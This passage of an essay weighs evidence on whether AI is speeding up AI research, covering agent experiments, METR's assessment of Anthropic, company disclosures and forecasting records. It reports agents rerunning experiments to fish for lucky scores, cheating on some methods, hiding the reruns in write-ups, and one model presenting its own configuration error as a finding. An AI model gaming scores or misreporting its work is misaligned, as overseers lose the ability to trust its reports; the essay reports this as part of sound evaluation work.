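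As Chen and colleagues point out, this isn't a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it too high on average. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points above the methods' true score.

Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison whose result is harder to explain away. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. If a lack of good ideas had been holding the agents back on these problems, the researchers' ideas should have helped, although the agents were free to abandon them.

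In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This resembles the loop in the growth models, in which one AI helps build a better one, but the training improved the model's behaviour on ten known faults, not its capability.

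Epoch AI tested capability research more directly, and the agents mostly failed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Chen and colleagues caught agents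 cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, and in two-thirds of those cases the agents had also repeated runs to get a lucky score.

The agents in both studies had a score to improve, so that doesn't explain why the results differed. Two other differences may explain it. First, Epoch's agents had to match a published method, which is one of the successes among the many ideas that researchers try, while Chen's agents had to beat ideas that nobody had tested. Second, the studies differed in how much compute each attempt needed. A budget of 3,000 chip-hours allows 6,000 attempts if each takes half an hour on one chip, but only 30 if each takes 100 chip-hours. Testing a method like SDPO probably takes much more compute than testing a fix for a small model, and testing one for the largest models takes even more. Success at experiments that need little compute is therefore weak evidence that AI could do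 the research behind the next leading model.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. Neither fully matched the original, so AI has trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out.

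### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers no program could grade. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

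They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

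Small tests can make the better of two methods look worse. Suppose a new method is 2 points better than the old one, but chance typically moves any single result by 3 points. If you test each method once, the new one will score lower about 32% of the time. If you test each nine times and compare the averages, that falls to about 8%. An agent that tries its most ambitious idea first and drops it after one bad result will often discard its best work. Fable 5.1 may have done this with SDPO.

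The agents also had their own AI reviewing system. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended accepting a paper, and it found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing score, which developers could use to train models to do better research. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

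One test of research judgement gives little reason to think that AI models match experienced researchers yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers on 77% of the 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed on 60%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points, so Fable 5 was probably a little better than guessing but well short of the researchers.

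TASTE measures whether a model agrees with researchers, not whether it is right about which project would succeed. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which partly addresses this objection, compares more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals from the literature available in 2025. They found the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared. That suggests the models' unusual ideas were mostly worse, rather than good ideas that researchers had missed. But the experts were predicting success, and nobody carried out the proposals to test those predictions.

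The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. The core team had already argued in public that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, although this time the agent found realistic data. They couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's experiment.

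Blind peer review would remove the graders' bias, but developers can easily exploit it by submitting many papers. In 2025 a workshop accepted one of three papers that an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 had written and its developers had submitted. If reviewers accept 10% of weak papers and a developer submits 20, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%. An acceptance is therefore informative only if the developer also reports the rejections.

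### Ordinary work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In November, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Measured against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though their benchmark scores, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, are roughly equal.

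The finding that no model passed any task may understate what the models can do, because a model has to meet every requirement to pass. If a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one, it will pass about 1% of the time at 65% per requirement, 14% at 82%, and 60% at 95%. Real requirements aren't independent, but models can similarly improve a great deal before they pass anything, and then begin to pass quickly. The result also depends on which tasks Epoch chooses. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a simple chart-making task was removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, we will learn little from zero passes on the rest.

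The kind of mistakes a model makes matters as well as the number. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that errors like this could build up in research that is hard to supervise, until people are confident in a false result.

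People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

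That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both margins of error included no benefit, but METR thought the figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The original trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own productivity, including those that AI companies run on their staff.

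### Will the gap close?

| Task | What agents could measure as they worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a known fault in a small model | A score after each 30-minute run | Beat untested human ideas |
| Match a recent training method | A score, probably at a higher cost per try | 15% of the human method's gain at best |
| Answer an open research question | Only the opinions of AI reviewers | The original authors rejected both papers |
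| Choose the better research proposal | Nothing | Between chance and human level |
| Do Epoch's work | Some parts, such as whether code runs | 82% of the employee standard at best |

A critic can read this pattern as a lasting gap, as we would expect if models stop improving wherever they lack graded practice. The failures also seem to persist. *InnovatorBench* reports impatience and poor resource management in older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, and Kirgis and colleagues found both problems again in the agents they tested in 2026.

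A defender can point to faster improvement elsewhere. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their kind of test than models would have done a year earlier. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score on Epoch's work tasks, at 65%. If the November tasks were comparable, Anthropic's next version gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Kirgis and colleagues also got better papers from Opus 4.8 when they let it reason at length, but the papers still weren't good enough.

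Overall, the evidence favours the defender on ordinary work, where quality is rising and one task has already passed the threshold. On research judgement, it slightly favours the critic, but nobody has followed enough models for long enough to be confident. Patel's argument from mathematics doesn't settle the matter, because it is about fields where people can check the answers and give AI plenty of practice.

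Even a lasting gap in judgement might not slow AI progress much. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score. Humans could also keep choosing the questions while AI did the rest. A critic who relies on the gap therefore has to show that better AI, or a takeover, requires the kind of judgement that models lack.

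Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with each new generation of models would help show which of the two readings is right. Like the test of language models proposed earlier, it would compare work that experts grade blind with work that a computer grades. Researchers could use 40 unpublished, open-ended research questions and 40 computer-graded problems, and give every agent the same time and money. At $3,000 per question, the research questions would cost $120,000 in fees for each model, plus the chips and the experts' time.

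The questions would have to be new each time, because the answers to old ones may be in later models' training data, as happened with SDPO. New questions might be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers should also test the previous generation of models on them. Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI has automated each one. Researchers could use that list to choose questions that matter for building better models, not only for publishing papers.

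Suppose experts accept 4 of the 40 papers in the first round. If they accept about 16 from models two generations later, while the previous models still get about 4 accepted on the same questions, the gap is closing, which is evidence against the critic's reading. If they still accept only 4 or 5 after three generations, while scores on the computer-graded problems have risen steeply, the critic will have much better evidence for a lasting gap than anyone has now.

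## Company records: is AI speeding up AI development?

Outside experimenters can't afford to train a leading model, so they can't watch AI do the research behind the next one. The companies that train these models can, and by autumn 2026 three of them had released some of their observations. These records are good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but weaker evidence that AI was the main cause. They provide much less evidence about whether the speed-up will sustain itself. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

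### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could decline any request, and METR did not ask for or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

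METR measured improvement with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, dating them by when most employees got access. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Based on all the evidence it had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. It summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds as if it covers every kind of ability.

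The estimate also depends on how METR did the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the wider range in the third row comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

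Brock's complaint about scales is a serious problem here, because a claim that models are getting better *faster* makes sense only if equal steps on the scale mean equal improvements. Suppose a model line gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If each point at the top of the scale represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, progress hasn't sped up. Even METR's lowest estimate is above 1, which is some reassurance, but an estimate of 1.1 would hardly be worth reporting.

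Unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was rather slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it is.

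### What caused the speed-up?

Companies can make better models by training them with more computing power, without help from AI researchers. METR, which had Anthropic's training compute figures, says it could confidently rule out faster growth in that compute as the explanation for the extra progress. That progress must then have come mostly from better methods, better data or other improvements in how Anthropic uses its chips.

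Attributing those improvements to AI is harder. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a judgement it calls substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it by about 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

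In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough at the time. So Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

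This is a good objection. It would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, since OpenAI's speed-up would already have raised the earlier rate. METR's own explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation. The two disagree about whether AI had become the main cause by October 2026, and METR's reasons for thinking it had are in the redacted evidence.

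Another possible cause is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the final training of a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

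If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. AI's share then falls from METR's 80% to 44% (0.8 × 0.55).

Tadepalli infers how much research compute Anthropic added from what the company had reason to do, since the public can't see the actual amount. If chips were scarce or expensive, Anthropic may have added much less, and AI's share would be higher. The right share also depends on the question. Chips that Anthropic bought because AI made them more useful can count toward AI's share when predicting what the company will achieve next year, but not when asking whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed supply of chips.

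### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding. She works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that software is only one source of progress, so if growth in training compute hasn't changed, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

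Her second step is that labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiments matter equally and the growth in compute for experiments hasn't changed, labour must be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she puts the factor needed today at around 10, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

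Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they responded to informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's figure is also less impressive than it looks, because her calculation assumes that extra labour caused nearly all of the speedup. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, her model requires 6.25 times as much labour. If that compute also rose to 2.5 times its trend, 2.5 times as much labour would be enough.

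### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

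Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR's independence gives its judgment some weight. METR has published complaints about Anthropic's own reports, so it does not merely repeat the company's claims. In May, it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not "adequately support its conclusion". It objected in particular to the report's use of a staff survey, which had a small sample and problems with its questions (METR, 2026).

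METR had a more specific complaint about the August report, suggesting that Anthropic would have told readers more by putting the speedup from AI at "roughly two" rather than "less than two". In the published version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

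The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, so readers would naturally take the wording to mean that the company was comfortably below it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

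As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its share-sale filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

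The filing is a forecast by a company that has inside knowledge but also wants to sell shares, so a defender can't cite it as a second measurement that confirms METR's. Cotra thinks METR's findings already meet the threshold without any forecast. That conclusion depends on accepting both the doubling and AI's role in it, and outsiders can't check either.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

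AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much time people spent, since one short instruction counts as much as a day of rewriting. If people spend no time on the other 12% of changes, halving the human time on the 88% with AI would let the same staff make 2.3 times as many changes, while saving only a tenth of that time would let them make 1.3 times as many.

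Anthropic also says that Claude writes a large majority of the code it adds to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Two companies that both use AI for most of their coding have therefore reported very different effects on progress, which is a reason not to treat the share of code written by AI as a measure of research speed. The amount of code is a little more informative. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use it to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. If half their work isn't coding, and that half limits everything else, their output of useful code could only double even if coding took no time. A larger rise would suggest that the other work has sped up too, unless much of the extra code is wasted. One reader objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without making any given idea more likely to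 be good.

On 29 November, in an interview reported by The News International, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report. AI may have become much more useful in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps to build its successors. That can be true even if the overall pace stays the same, since AI's help might only be making up for ideas that have become harder to find. Without newer figures from the company, the October report is the better evidence because it at least refers to a measured trend.

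OpenAI has released data on how much of its research can be done by AI. In Smith's summary of the debate, Naam concludes from the data that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Theo Jaffee makes a similar argument on X and adds that AI can't yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks.

They are right that this is a long way from AI doing all the research. A model that succeeds at 80% of short tasks will finish a project that needs ten of them in a row only 11% of the time if it works alone. But it could still help a researcher a great deal. Suppose checking its work takes 10% of the time the tasks used to take, and the researcher redoes the 20% that failed. The tasks now take 30% of the original time, so that part of the work goes more than three times as fast. OpenAI's data on completed tasks are therefore compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic. The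 small rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI, which Naam also cites, is better evidence that the benefit to research as a whole has been modest.

### Would the speed-up sustain itself?

Even if AI has accelerated AI development, the acceleration could be a one-time increase in speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. He has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

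Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. He thinks METR's findings show the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He learns less from them about the second stage, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. But he thinks the doubling rules out the strictest bottleneck views, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. This inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because Anthropic's researchers would then have had the extra chips.

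His point about the third stage is a problem for critics who doubt AI's role. If AI didn't supply the extra effort, Anthropic's own effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would mean a higher return to research, which would make the feedback loop stronger once AI does all the research. Critics can avoid this conclusion by showing that the extra progress came from a source that will run out, such as a late switch to reasoning models.

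*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and a year is a short time for a shortage of chips or electricity to develop.

### Disclosures that would test the claim

Naam, the best-known sceptic about the strength of the loop, wants better data too. Companies could release most of what both sides need without revealing how they train their models:

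| Disclosure | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Scores for every internal model on tests that outsiders choose, with the date when staff first used it | Whether the pace has risen, and whether it is still rising |
| Research compute, training compute and headcount each quarter, as multiples of their level in early 2025 | How much of the speed-up has causes other than AI |
| The share of research spending that goes on running AI | How strong the loop is now |
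| Trials in which some teams get a new model later than others, at random | How much a better model speeds up research |

The trials would be the most useful, because only they would separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed at the same time. A company with 40 research teams could give 20 of them, chosen at random, a new internal model a month early and compare how much each group improved its part of the system. Nobody would have to work without AI, the condition that drove programmers away from METR's trial. The comparison would still be imperfect, because early teams might use chips that the others needed, which would exaggerate the benefit, or share what they found, which would hide some of it.

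Some evidence may be too sensitive to publish even as multiples, but companies could let more outsiders see it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether METR's 80% depends on who is guessing.

More data won't settle the dispute if each side can fit them to its own theory. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this could happen because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. They should therefore state their predictions before the next figures appear. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old rate. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising with each new model, even after adjusting for any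 extra chips and staff. With error margins as wide as METR's, one more year of data might not be enough to tell twice the old rate from three times, but it should be enough to tell twice from six times.

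## Forecasts and surveys: who has been right about AI progress?

Company records go back only a couple of years, but people have been forecasting AI capabilities for much longer, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. Most of the recent ones underestimated progress, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI is about to stop improving. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI to kill everyone, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that.

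### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest test of AI forecasts. In it, 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

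By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
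| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove much, because events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in every 43 cases. But both groups were surprised four times in the same direction, and the superforecasters were surprised more.

The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the AI experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', so if you trusted the groups equally before, the odds are now 3.7 to one in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to one, which is far too high because the tests aren't independent. Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together.

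Over all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts made larger errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected about half as much, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which could explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology.

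Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend.

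Defenders who extend a trend line for three years are using a method that skilled people struggle to beat. Critics can say that predicting "nothing dramatic will happen" is usually right too. Neither method has a track record over the several decades that some versions of the doom argument cover.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The tournament's forecasters had never seen ChatGPT, so their mistakes are understandable. People who made forecasts in 2025 had less excuse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

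| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
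| AI researchers: a solution to an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months. A delay of up to a year is small for a product launch, but if the same ratio applied to superintelligence, a prediction of five years could take fifteen.

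Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued. He also underestimated how much progress small gains at low scores represent. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. So a model that has just reached 4% is closer to 50% than it looks.

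AI's progress in mathematics surprised even the optimists. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make advances of this kind, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus, like Pinker in his guess about the trophies, confidently ruled out something that AI then did. A critic who proposes a limit on AI's abilities today should explain why it is better founded than those earlier claims.

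The period Todd considered was short, though, and progress in it was unusually fast. Other periods would favour the sceptics. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. So the record shows that people adjusted too slowly once progress had sped up, not that optimists about AI are always right. People could make the opposite mistake if progress slows down.

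Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, but they underestimated how well it would do on tests and how much people would pay for it. These results fit the view of critics who accept that AI's abilities are growing but doubt that this quickly gives it power.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo is the best-known forecaster of fast AI progress and one of the people most worried about it. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated models that reason step by step, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well and counts it as evidence for the forecasters he calls "the crazy AI people".

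One successful scenario could be luck, since people remember the scenarios that came true and forget the rest. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is a fairer test because readers knew about it before its predictions could be checked.

Its dates depend on when AI will be able to do the work of the best programmers at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. The forecasters estimated this in two ways. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for that work. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering, then added time for each difference between the benchmark and the real job. A separate model estimated how quickly automated programmers would lead to superintelligence.

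In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the first stage in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the time-horizon method assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 36 more, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

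| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

Under the assumed curve, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach the goal nine months after one that could manage hour-long tasks. So the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measurements. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly.

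The criticism of the formula is right, but the idea behind the formula is reasonable. A person who can manage a project for a year can probably manage one for two years, so later doublings might well be easier. METR has since found that time horizons are doubling about twice as fast as it originally estimated. That supports the idea that doublings get faster, but it could be a one-time speedup, and it is not evidence that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

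Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's points and corrected the model. In December 2025 the team replaced it with a new model, which put the automation of programming a few years later than the old one had.

Events have so far been slower than the AI 2027 scenario, but not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90%. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

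The forecasters gave themselves these grades, which depend on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures.

In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027. They calculate that at 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75%, counting from April 2025, gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expect growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would make these dates later, while faster research by AI would make them earlier.

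All the predictions graded so far come from the early part of the story, which is about benchmarks, money and coding tools. The later part, in which AI deceives its makers and kills everyone, depends on premises 3, 4 and 5 of the doom argument. Getting the early part nearly right is good evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors understand the pace of AI development, but little evidence that they are right about what a superintelligence would want.

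### What AI researchers expect

Surveys cover far more people and include direct questions about extinction. The estimate of 2054 in Todd's comparison comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2024. Alexander reports that, of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had run a nearly identical survey in 2023, writing to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 15% responded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that survey's methods in detail.

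About 85% of the people invited to the survey didn't answer, and those who did may be unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts replies, fairly convincingly, that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median answer on extinction as the whole group, 5%.

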